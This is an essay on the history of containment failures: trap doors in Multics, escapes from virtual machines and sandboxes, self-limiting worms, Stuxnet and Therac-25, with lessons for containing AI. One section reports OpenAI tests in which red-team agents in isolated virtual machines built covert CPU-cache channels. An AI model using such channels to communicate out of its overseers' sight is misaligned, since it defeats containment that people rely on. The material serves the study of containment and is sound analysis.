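The most worrying experiment tested whether quality checks would catch a trap door, a hidden entrance planted in a program. Karger and Schell placed a harmless one in the version of Multics under development at MIT. The checks missed it, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon's machine. The 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when a thorough audit at General Motors came across an odd error. Ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding a trap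 door that opens only for a secret key, since the testers would have to guess the key.

The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, so that the customer could rebuild the system from it. Rebuilding would protect against trap doors hidden in the finished product only if the customer could trust the compiler, the program that does the rebuilding. Nobody had thought of the compiler as part of the security system, but Karger and Schell pointed out that someone could put a trap door in it, and it would then insert trap doors into everything it built.

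The two men concluded that Multics was not secure and that the Air Force could not use it where some users had no clearance. They still thought it was significantly better than other systems of the time. With some improvements, they believed, it could serve a community in which everyone was cleared at least to Secret, assuming that none of them would attack it. More open use would require rebuilding it around a small "security kernel" of the kind Anderson's panel had recommended.

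The people who designed Multics knew that it had security holes. By February 1974 MIT had reached Saltzer's *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (1974), a memo on known, unrepaired weaknesses that went to 19 people, including Schell. Saltzer's (1974) paper on Multics's protection mechanisms also ends with several known weaknesses. Both documents are later than the Air Force's attacks, so they may partly reflect what the designers had learned from them.

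In September 1973 a Phoenix newspaper carried a Honeywell press release stating that the Air Force had found some security problems, that Honeywell had fixed them all, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. Karger and Schell call this false. The press release may have been salesmanship, but Honeywell's earlier refusal looks like overconfidence. The company was a defence supplier, the Ware report had already warned that nobody could test an operating system completely, and there is no sign that Honeywell had evidence to the contrary.

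Honeywell later added stronger access controls and, unlike other manufacturers, shipped them to all its customers. Application developers therefore had to make their programs work under them. But the Air Force cancelled its computer security research in August 1976, including the project to build a Multics kernel, and nobody did the rebuilding that the evaluators had called essential.

Karger and Schell concluded in 2002 that security had got worse. They saw few if any fundamentally new types of flaw, but found that most products lacked protections that Multics had in the early 1970s. For example, one of the most common attacks in 2002 was the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and overwrites something important. Buffer overflows were rare on Multics because of its programming language and several hardware features. Newer systems were also much larger.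 An example set of security rules for one hardened version of Linux took up more than 2.5 times as much space as the whole core of Multics in 1973. People were connecting these weaker systems to the internet, though no one had thought even the improved Multics suitable for that environment.

The paper compares designs and does not count break-ins. Multics never faced anything like the internet of 2002, so nobody knows how well it would have done there. The paper's writers also had a stake in its conclusion, since each had helped build one of the two secure kernels it offers as proof that better systems were possible. Still, the technical comparison is detailed and persuasive, and it undermines the assumption that isolation improves automatically as computers do. According to the paper, vendors said customers would not pay for high security, while customers said nobody had offered it to them.

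### Adding another layer

Most of the industry tried to add a layer of isolation around or beneath the operating system instead of rebuilding it. IBM's VM/370, released in 1972, gave each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Stuart Madnick and John Donovan of MIT argued in 1973 that this was safer than an ordinary system because the control program separating the virtual machines was relatively small, and an intruder would have to defeat both it and the operating system above. If an attack has a one in a hundred chance of defeating each, and the chances are independent, it has a one in ten thousand chance of defeating both.

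That calculation holds for an intruder who starts as an ordinary user of somebody else's operating system. A VM/370 user who wanted to attack other users already controlled a whole virtual machine, and only the control program separated it from theirs. In 1976 the IBM researchers Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips published a penetration study that found flaws in the control program too. Most of them involved input and output, where the control program had to act on a user's behalf. The researchers also found that the system's relative simplicity was its best protection, which supports half of the argument for virtual machines. The System Development Corporation attempted a more thorough repair than patching by rebuilding VM/370 around a security kernel, but the result was considerably slower.

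Sun Microsystems launched Java in 1995 with the promise that a web browser could safely run small programs from any website. The browser checked each program before running it, then kept it in a sandbox with no access to the user's files. By 1996 Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton University had found several flaws, at least one of which let a hostile web page take over the visitor's computer. Sun and the browser company Netscape patched the flaws, but the Princeton group argued that Java would need significant redesign before anyone could easily make it secure. Attackers were still exploiting Java in browsers in the early 2010s. Browser makers finally dealt with the problem by dropping support for Java, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, removed the browser component in 2018.

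Virtual machines had become popular on ordinary servers, and security researchers were using them to study malicious programs that they would not have dared to run otherwise. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy of Google tested several widely used virtual machine products by feeding them random and malformed input. He found flaws in all of them, some of which would have let a program escape to the host computer. Simulated hardware devices were a weak point, as they had been in the VM/370 study 31 years earlier. As well as fixing individual flaws, Ormandy recommended removing unneeded devices and giving the virtual machine itself as few privileges as possible, on the assumption that someone would eventually break out of it.

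All these layers relied on the processor to keep each program's memory separate. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in most modern processors. These processors start some work early to save time, and programs could use the traces it left to infer data they had no permission to read. Manufacturers and software companies changed operating systems, browsers and the processors' internal code, and some of these changes slowed computers noticeably. The main fix for Meltdown was effective, but researchers kept finding variants of Spectre for years. The failure probably reflected ignorance of a new risk more than overconfidence, because although specialists had long known that programs on the same processor could leak information, hardly anyone had foreseen this way of extracting it.

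People broke every one of these layers, but it is fairer to compare a program running inside a layer with the same program running without it. Someone who ran a downloaded program in 1994 usually gave it access to the whole computer, whereas a hostile Java program first had to find a flaw in the sandbox. Similarly, a program in a virtual machine has to break out before it can do anything to the host. Each layer therefore seems to have reduced the risk from any given program.

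But the layers also changed which programs people were willing to run. Because of Java's sandbox, people ran strangers' code just by visiting a web page, and cloud companies run unrelated customers' programs on the same processor because they trust virtual machines to keep them apart. A layer can halve the chance that any one program escapes and still increase the number of escapes, if people respond by running ten times as many hostile programs. There are no reliable totals of escapes for either virtual machines or Java in the browser. I would guess that virtual machines have been good overall, since cloud companies run enormous numbers of them and publicly known escapes from one customer's machine to another's are rare, but Java in the browser may well have done more harm than good.

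### OpenAI's tests of October 2026

Many AI agents now run in virtual machines. In October 2026, after its agents' breach of Hugging Face and a later lapse in its network controls, OpenAI published tests of its own isolation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer exchanged made-up secrets, even though they had no network connection to each other and no shared writable files.

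OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate through covert channels. In most of the tests, it also pointed them towards a channel or gave them a method, and most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to use. The tests are therefore evidence of what agents can do when asked, but they show very little about whether agents would try this unprompted. Spectre and Meltdown were worse in one respect, because they did not require the victim's program to cooperate, whereas a covert channel needs a cooperating sender and receiver. An attacker who has taken control of an agent could supply both.

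Researchers showed in 2017 that two virtual machines rented from Amazon could communicate covertly, fast enough to carry a remote login session. An agent can now do much of the work that once required specialists. When testing its defences, OpenAI gave its agents extensive help, including the source code of its infrastructure and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. This makes the tests harder for the defences to pass than many real situations would be, which seems right for a test of containment. In some tests, OpenAI gave the agents full control of the host machine from the start to see whether the outer defences would still keep them off the internet.

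Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now uses such tests in the safety cases that determine whether training and evaluations go ahead. Anderson's objection to tiger teams still applies, because finding several channels doesn't show that there are no others. OpenAI doesn't seem to claim otherwise, since it expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. But it also counts any communication outside the permitted channels as a failure of containment, and such communication is very hard to rule out on shared hardware. Giving each agent its own computer would remove the shared processor and disc, but at the kind of expense the Air Force was trying to avoid in 1972.

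## Self-spreading programs with built-in limits

Isolation depends on somebody controlling the machine a program runs on. A program that copies itself from computer to computer may reach machines whose owners have never heard of it, so its author may try to build limits into the program itself. The usual limits are a cap on the number of copies, a check that makes a new copy quit if the machine already has one, an expiry date, and a command that tells every copy to stop.

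A built-in limit spreads with the program, which makes it fragile. A fault in the program can also damage the limit, and the author can't easily correct a mistake once copies are running on other people's computers. A limit outside the program avoids these problems. For example, the biologist Thomas Ray kept the self-copying programs of his Tierra project inside a simulated computer.

### The Xerox worm

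In the late 1970s, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, had more than 100 computers called Altos on a local network. At night many of them only tested their own memory. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an attempt to use the idle machines as one large computer. The program looked for an idle Alto, copied itself there, and repeated this until it had as many machines as it needed. Shoch and Hupp called it a worm, after a program in a John Brunner novel that nobody could kill without destroying the network. The Xerox worms did jobs such as displaying a cartoon of the day, placing wake-up calls by telephone and testing the connections between up to 120 machines.

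Each copy, or segment, stored the number of machines the worm was supposed to occupy and a list of the other segments. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed and assigned one of themselves to find a replacement.

The cap therefore depended on the segments being able to exchange messages. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone temporarily disconnects the middle of the cable, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is whole again, the worm occupies four machines instead of two, even though every segment has followed its rules.

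One night the researchers left a small worm running to test this mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of Altos crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded a copy of itself onto the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted in transit between machines and could not start properly. The rule meant to limit the worm to a few machines also made it replace missing segments. Each crash left it short of a segment, so it kept looking for more machines.

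Nobody could stop the worm by hand, because the building was large, nothing showed which machines still had a working segment, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent a special message that told every segment to quit, whatever else it was doing. The worm stopped everywhere, leaving 100 machines around the building with no program running. An Alto in that state could not use the network, so somebody had to walk to each one and restart it.

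The emergency stop worked, and it is a good example of a safeguard prepared without overconfidence, because its designers had not assumed that the cap would hold. Nobody had to find or count the segments to use it. However, the surviving segments still had to be able to receive and act on the message. If the corruption had damaged that part of the program in segments that kept running, the cap and the stop could have failed together in a common-cause failure.

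Afterwards, Shoch and Hupp added a separate "worm watcher" program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. They also made the segments exchange more information, and a segment that repeatedly failed to hear from the others would now treat the fault as its own and shut down. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

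They had also promised the Altos' users that no worm would damage a disk left in an idle machine. They could promise this with some confidence because they had left out the disk driver, the software needed to operate a disk drive. A rule against writing to the disk might have failed if the program malfunctioned, but even a badly corrupted worm was very unlikely to write to a disk without a driver.

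### Cohen's virus experiments

The Xerox worm used machines that had reported themselves idle. A computer virus attaches itself to other programs and runs whenever somebody runs them. Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, was the first to treat viruses formally. He claimed that the first virus was conceived on 3 November 1983 for a security seminar. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford mentions accounts of other viruses at least a year earlier, including one written by a student at Texas A&M University.

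Cohen wrote his virus in eight hours and got permission to test it on a shared university computer. He hid it in a new program for displaying files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. To limit the experiment, he carried out every infection by hand, designed the virus to do no damage and to leave traces he could follow, and cleaned the files afterwards.

In all five runs, the virus gave Cohen full control of the system in under an hour. The runs took under 30 minutes on average, and the fastest took less than five. Cohen had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him. Even users who knew an attack was under way ran infected programs.

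When Cohen announced his results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the machine, including his plan to add monitoring that might have tracked viruses. He then prepared prototypes for three other kinds of system, which took 6 to 30 hours each, and negotiated for months to test them. The administrators refused to allow the tests or to let him study old activity logs with the private details removed.

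In July 1984, another site did let him test a virus, on a machine that separated users by security clearance and that the staff set aside entirely for the experiment. The virus infected its first program after 18 hours of computer time and later crossed from a lower security level to a higher one. The machine's rules kept people without clearance from reading secrets, but let people with clearance run programs written by those with lower clearance, which allowed the virus to spread upward.

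This account is Cohen's own, and the administrators who refused him might have told it differently. They had a reasonable case against more live tests. Their machine held other people's files, five runs had ended with a student in full control, and a mistake in a sixth could have harmed users who had never agreed to take part. Refusing removed that risk but not the much larger one that somebody else would write a virus. Writing one had taken Cohen a single working day, and people could still run whatever appeared on the bulletin board.

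The refusal to allow monitoring or the study of old logs is harder to defend. Neither could have spread a virus, and both might have shown how quickly one would move among the system's users. The refusals kept the administrators from learning more about the risk and probably did not reduce it. By 1988 viruses were common on personal computers, and there is no sign that the refusals delayed them. Unlike refusing a test, leaving a system unchanged after five successful attacks comes close to claiming that the system is contained, unless the administrators knew the danger and had decided to accept it.

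### The Morris worm

By 1988 there were good reasons to expect that a self-spreading program might spread beyond its author's control. Shoch and Hupp had written in a leading computing journal that controlling growth was the biggest problem in managing a worm. In December 1987 a Christmas greeting that mailed itself to everyone on the recipient's address list had clogged IBM's worldwide network.

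On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. The worm entered computers through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate.

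The ruling also describes the limits Morris built in. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each new copy checked for an earlier one. But Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report an existing copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also relied on people shutting their computers down, typically every week or two, which would kill any copies that had accumulated.

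Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, and Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, worked from the program itself. Both write that a random one in seven copies skipped the check altogether and became "immortal", whereas the court describes a rule that applied to every seventh positive answer. The average effect of the override is about the same in either version.

If 70 copies arrive at a computer every hour, 60 take part in the check, and ten ignore it and stay for good. After five hours the computer has 50 permanent copies, each using processing time and attacking other machines. In general, the number of permanent copies is one-seventh of the hourly arrivals multiplied by the hours since the last restart.

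Under this formula, Morris's plan could limit a computer restarted weekly to at most one permanent copy between restarts only if no more than seven copies arrived that week, or one a day. The real rate was far higher. Spafford records that a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell computers between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If they had all succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have been running there by the end of that period.

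Morris's rule also set no maximum number of copies. The Xerox worm had a target number, and its segments stopped spreading once their own count reached it. Morris's rule fixed only the share of arrivals that would stay, so twice as many arrivals meant twice as many permanent copies. Those copies then attacked more machines, which produced more arrivals. Changing one in seven to one in 700 would have made permanent copies accumulate a hundred times more slowly at a given rate of arrivals, but their number would still have had no limit.

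Even the copies that obeyed the check did not quit immediately. Whenever two copies met, one was chosen at random to quit, but it first kept guessing passwords and attacking other machines for some time. New copies also had no record of the machines their parents had infected, so they kept trying to reinfect them. Spafford adds that a copy on a heavily loaded machine could fail to contact the others and run indefinitely, which made the check less reliable under the overload it was supposed to prevent.

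Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Seeley listed it as one of several causes. Seeley suggested simulating the worm's population control, which might have shown how much each fault contributed.

Seeley's timeline for the main computer science machine at the University of Utah shows how fast the copies accumulated. On a normal evening, an average of 0.5 to 2 jobs were waiting to run on it. The worm arrived at 8.49 pm Pacific time, and by 10.01 pm the average was 16. Five minutes later the machine had reached its limit of 100 running programs and nobody could use it. A staff member killed all the copies at 10.20, but by 10.41 new ones had pushed the average to 27. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, as Morris had expected, but this helped for only a few minutes while neighbouring machines were still infected.

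### The missing stop command

Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected, but he had not built in an emergency stop. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted anonymous instructions for blocking the worm about eight hours after its release. The message had to travel over the network that the worm had disrupted. Operators fighting the worm had shut down a computer that should have passed it on, and the message took almost two days to arrive.

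A stop command might have helped Morris control his worm, but it would have conflicted with the rest of the design. Unlike Shoch and Hupp, who wanted their worm to be easy to kill, Morris wanted his to survive attempts to kill it. A system administrator who studied the program might have been able to send the stop command too. Morris had already weakened the worm's check for earlier copies to make it harder to kill.

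*Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that Cornell's commission of inquiry called the release a juvenile act and accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of its probable consequences. On his lawyer's advice, Morris had declined to be interviewed, so the commission had to infer his state of mind from files and from other people.

But Morris would have had less reason to write the check if he had not cared at all about overload, although the check also helped to hide the worm. The appeal court found that he had underestimated how often copies would meet. Federal officials told Spafford that Cornell's records showed early versions being tested on campus machines, but a small test would have revealed little about reinfection across a network of 60,000 computers. Morris was probably both reckless and overconfident, because he risked other people's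 computers on an estimate for which he had no good evidence, even though the sum above takes only a minute. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### How many machines the worm infected

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, states that no official count exists. The figure appeared in press reports and reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole Internet.

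One university is a poor sample for estimating how many computers the worm infected, because it could run on only two makes of computer, and the share of machines of those makes varied from place to place. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down over 120 machines and found that the worm had infected between a third and a half of them. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attacks in 12 hours, but none of the machines attacked was vulnerable. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated a total of 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines, and Spafford's estimate of less than 5% also implies roughly 3,000 at most.

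"A few thousand" is therefore a safer estimate of the number of infected computers than 6,000. The GAO wrote that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers, but its summary page for the report leaves out "reportedly". The cost is even less certain, and the Harvard researcher's estimate ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Most of the cost was lost computing and staff time, because Morris had written no destructive code and the worm destroyed no files. Experts told the GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files on every machine it reached.

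### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, had more elaborate limits. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, though neither has acknowledged this. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to reach them through USB sticks and local networks, without directions from outside.

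The security company Symantec analyzed the Stuxnet worm and found several built-in limits. An infected USB stick could pass the worm to only three computers, and only within 21 days. The worm skipped any computer that carried a certain marker, and it was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Its destructive code ran only if it found industrial equipment arranged like its target.

By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 150 countries. Around 60% of them were in Iran, and the other 40,000 or so were elsewhere.

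The limit of three computers per stick did not cap the total number of infections, because every newly infected computer could infect new sticks, each with its own allowance of three. If every computer infected one stick and every stick used its full allowance, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 computers. An outbreak dies out only if each infected computer leads to fewer than one new infection on average, and the limit allowed three per stick. The limit also did not apply to local networks, where the worm could spread without a stick. The expiry date did not stop the spread in 2010 because it was still almost two years away.

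The limit on Stuxnet's destructive code seems to have held. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its network in 2010 and reported no damage, and nobody has confirmed that it wrecked equipment anywhere except Natanz. Still, thousands of organisations had to clean their computers. Each infected machine also held a copy that others could study, a problem that came up again with stolen hacking tools.

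People who have studied the case disagree about whether the worm's makers meant it to spread so far. In June 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported, from interviews with unnamed officials, that a programming error had allowed the worm to escape. In this account, it got onto an engineer's computer at Natanz and spread when he later connected the computer to the internet. Some of the Americans blamed a change made by the Israelis.

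Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, rejected the idea that Stuxnet had escaped. He argued in 2013 that it could spread only through local networks and USB sticks, and that contractors who worked at Natanz had probably carried it to their other customers. The worm also reported the names and addresses of infected computers to its operators. Langner took this as a sign that the operators had expected it to reach outsiders and wanted to track its spread, which might lead them to other Iranian facilities.

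Langner's explanation fits the worm's history better. In 2013 Symantec described an earlier version that spread only through the project files engineers use to program industrial equipment. The makers chose to replace it with versions that spread in many more ways. Sanger's sources also had a motive to call the spread a mistake and to blame someone else for it. But the makers probably cared how far the worm spread, since they included the limit on USB sticks. They may well have accepted some spread and underestimated how much there would be.

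To the extent that they accepted it, they were not overconfident, but they were taking risks with other people's computers, like the hypothetical team that knowingly used a leaky sandbox.

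## The Therac-25 and the replacement of hardware interlocks by software

The limits in the Xerox and Morris worms were part of the programs they were supposed to limit. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had a similar weakness because its manufacturer relied on software to prevent dangerous beam settings, which hardware had prevented on earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), but they could not obtain detailed information about how the manufacturer developed the software, so its reasons for some decisions remain uncertain.

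### How the wrong setting could kill

The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration before it entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the machine placed a target in the beam to convert the electrons into X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment.

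A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. It had a third position, with a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was supposed to stay off while the turntable was in this position.

If the high current came on when the turntable did not have the target and filter in place, a concentrated electron beam could hit the patient. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. For three of the six patients, the lowest estimates are at least 13,000 rads, though over a small part of the body.

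Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French partner. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from entering a dangerous state. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25, on sale from late 1982, around its computer and replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

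Leveson and Turner suggest that companies were replacing hardware interlocks with software because they thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or because they trusted software more than hardware. Nobody outside AECL knows which reason mattered more there, so the design alone doesn't prove overconfidence. AECL's safety analysis and its answers to hospitals are better evidence of it.

### A good record that belonged to the interlocks

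One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, developing it from the Therac-6 program. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, and because no software fault in that machine had injured anyone, there seemed to be good reason to trust the code.

At the University of Chicago, students learned radiotherapy on a Therac-20. The machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when a new class started, then ran without trouble for months. After the accidents in 1986, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered a fault also present in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

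The Therac-20's record was weak evidence of how the code would behave alone, because the interlocks had masked its errors. The blown fuses were better evidence of the software's faults. They had been occurring since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had interpreted them that way. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared routines.

AECL could not fairly be expected to have diagnosed a fault in a Chicago classroom in 1982, but a company planning to remove a safeguard can ask its customers how often it operates and why. If it operates three times a week and the customers don't know why, the company should probably keep it.

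The rules for approving new devices didn't correct the mistake. Before AECL sold the Therac-25, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification showing that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This process makes it easy for a new machine to benefit from an older one's record.

### The 1983 safety analysis

In March 1983 AECL produced a fault tree for the Therac-25, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes and gives each a probability. It left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and "under field conditions" had reduced such errors. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

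The assumption about wear is true but irrelevant, because a programming mistake is present from the first day. The appeal to field conditions is also weak. The Therac-25 had been on sale for only a few months, so most of the field experience presumably came from other machines, whose hardware could have hidden the errors.

The fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 100 billion) for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (1 in 250 million) for "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL's report did not justify either number. The report's assumptions suggest that both covered only hardware failures, even though the machine relied on software for almost all of its safety.

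Testing could not have supported numbers this small. A machine that runs for *n* hours without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n* per hour, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he changed this to 2,700 hours of use. Even if there were no failures in that time, 2,700 hours support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 900 per hour. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100 billion per hour would take about 34 million years of operation without a failure.

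A strong argument from the design could have justified a lower figure than testing alone could. For example, if a metal bolt blocks the beam, nobody needs to test it for millions of years. But AECL had removed many safeguards of this kind and had no comparable argument about the program.

AECL's analysis after the accidents used a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on how the Therac-25 had performed. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the new rate was ten million times the earlier one for selecting the wrong energy. At the new rate, the eleven machines AECL installed would have about two software failures a year in total if each ran 2,000 hours a year, though not all would be dangerous. The new figure was still crude because it applied one rate to every software error. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, compares this to assuming that every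 part of a car fails equally often.

According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as further evidence that it was safe. But a lethal error in one of every 20,000 treatments would be intolerable. If each of the eleven machines gave 20 treatments per working day, such an error would occur about every four months.

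### Marietta and Hamilton, 1985

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" when the beam came on, and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not.

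The woman's doctors at first attributed the reddening of her skin to her disease or to a normal reaction, and they kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. She lost a breast and the use of one arm. She sued in November, but AECL still did not investigate, and the other hospitals using the machine heard nothing.

AECL's first answer is partly excusable, because Still had asked a question rather than reported an accident, and the hospital's own specialists were confused by an injury they had never seen. The lack of an investigation after the lawsuit is much harder to excuse.

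On 26 July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down during a patient's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed four times, with the same result each time. This was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed it replaced had she lived.

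AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, and redesigned the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", meaning the hazard was at least 100,000 times less likely. But AECL told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

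AECL could not reasonably claim that repairing the switches had made the machine 100,000 times safer while also saying it was not sure they had caused the accident it was investigating. Even a perfect repair could remove only the risk that came from the switches. If they caused half of the machine's total risk, repairing them would make it twice as safe. For the machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switches must have caused at least 99.999% of the risk.

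Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied a switch's typical failure rate, about 1 in 100,000, by the failure rates of the other interlocks. That calculation would be valid only if the safeguards failed independently, and it would still leave out the software.

AECL told users they could return to normal procedures. But in September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian radiation authority asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. The authority also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to stop treatment completely, so that the operator could not press a key to continue. AECL cut the permitted retries from five to three but did not install the independent device.

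These warnings were specific, came from people who had studied the machine, and went directly to AECL, which could act on them. The company was clearly overconfident by this point, whether or not it had been when it designed the machine.

### Yakima, 1985

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment on a machine that already had the new switch system. Looking for an explanation, the hospital's staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986.

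AECL replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". It gave two pages of technical reasons and said there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident and the Marietta patient had already sued. The hospital recorded the cause of its own patient's injury as unknown. That patient survived with a minor disability after surgery.

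The hospital's physicist explained that the staff had not believed in an overdose because AECL had claimed an improvement of five orders of magnitude. People trusted this claim so much that they dismissed the injury as evidence against it. An unsupported number can therefore do more harm than an admission of ignorance, which would at least have left the hospital suspicious.

### Tyler, 1986

The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units. She pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had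 felt a shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him, and he died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said the company told him it knew of no other overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent firm found none, and the hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April.

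Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. The patient died on 1 May. Hager took the machine out of service immediately after the accident and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, until they could reproduce the fault. It occurred only when she edited quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she changed the treatment type during that time, the turntable could move to its new position while the beam kept its old settings. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that its staff had to type faster.

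The dose display also failed. The concentrated beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the radiation, so they registered a massive overdose as a substantial underdose. This was a common-cause failure, because the fault that caused the overdose also made the display useless.

AECL then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the key that operators used to move back and correct entries, and to disable the key with tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan. In September AECL wrote that its plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. AECL had still not provided the documented test plan that the FDA requested in July.

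### Yakima again, 1987

On 17 January 1987, a second patient at Yakima may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended total of 86. He had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL checked the hardware for a week before concluding that hardware alone was probably not the cause.

The cause was a different software fault. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and skipped the check whenever the counter was at zero. A routine that ran several hundred times during setup added one to the counter on each pass. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the command when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position.

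An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If he was right, AECL had repaired the wrong part when it claimed to have improved safety by five orders of magnitude.

In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. AECL's final plan, in July, included an independent hardware circuit that would shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse. It also included the independent position device that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985, before the last four overdoses.

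AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most critical parts of the program. The consultant found no errors in the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not provide much confidence in it because it was complex and time was short. Because of this remaining uncertainty, AECL added hardware interlocks as a second safeguard for both functions. In 1983, by contrast, it had left software out of the analysis because it knew of no software errors.

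### What carries over to containing AI

The danger of the Therac-25 was physical, and its software controlled that danger badly. The software did not escape from the computer where AECL had installed it, it had no aims of its own, and nobody was trying to defeat its checks.
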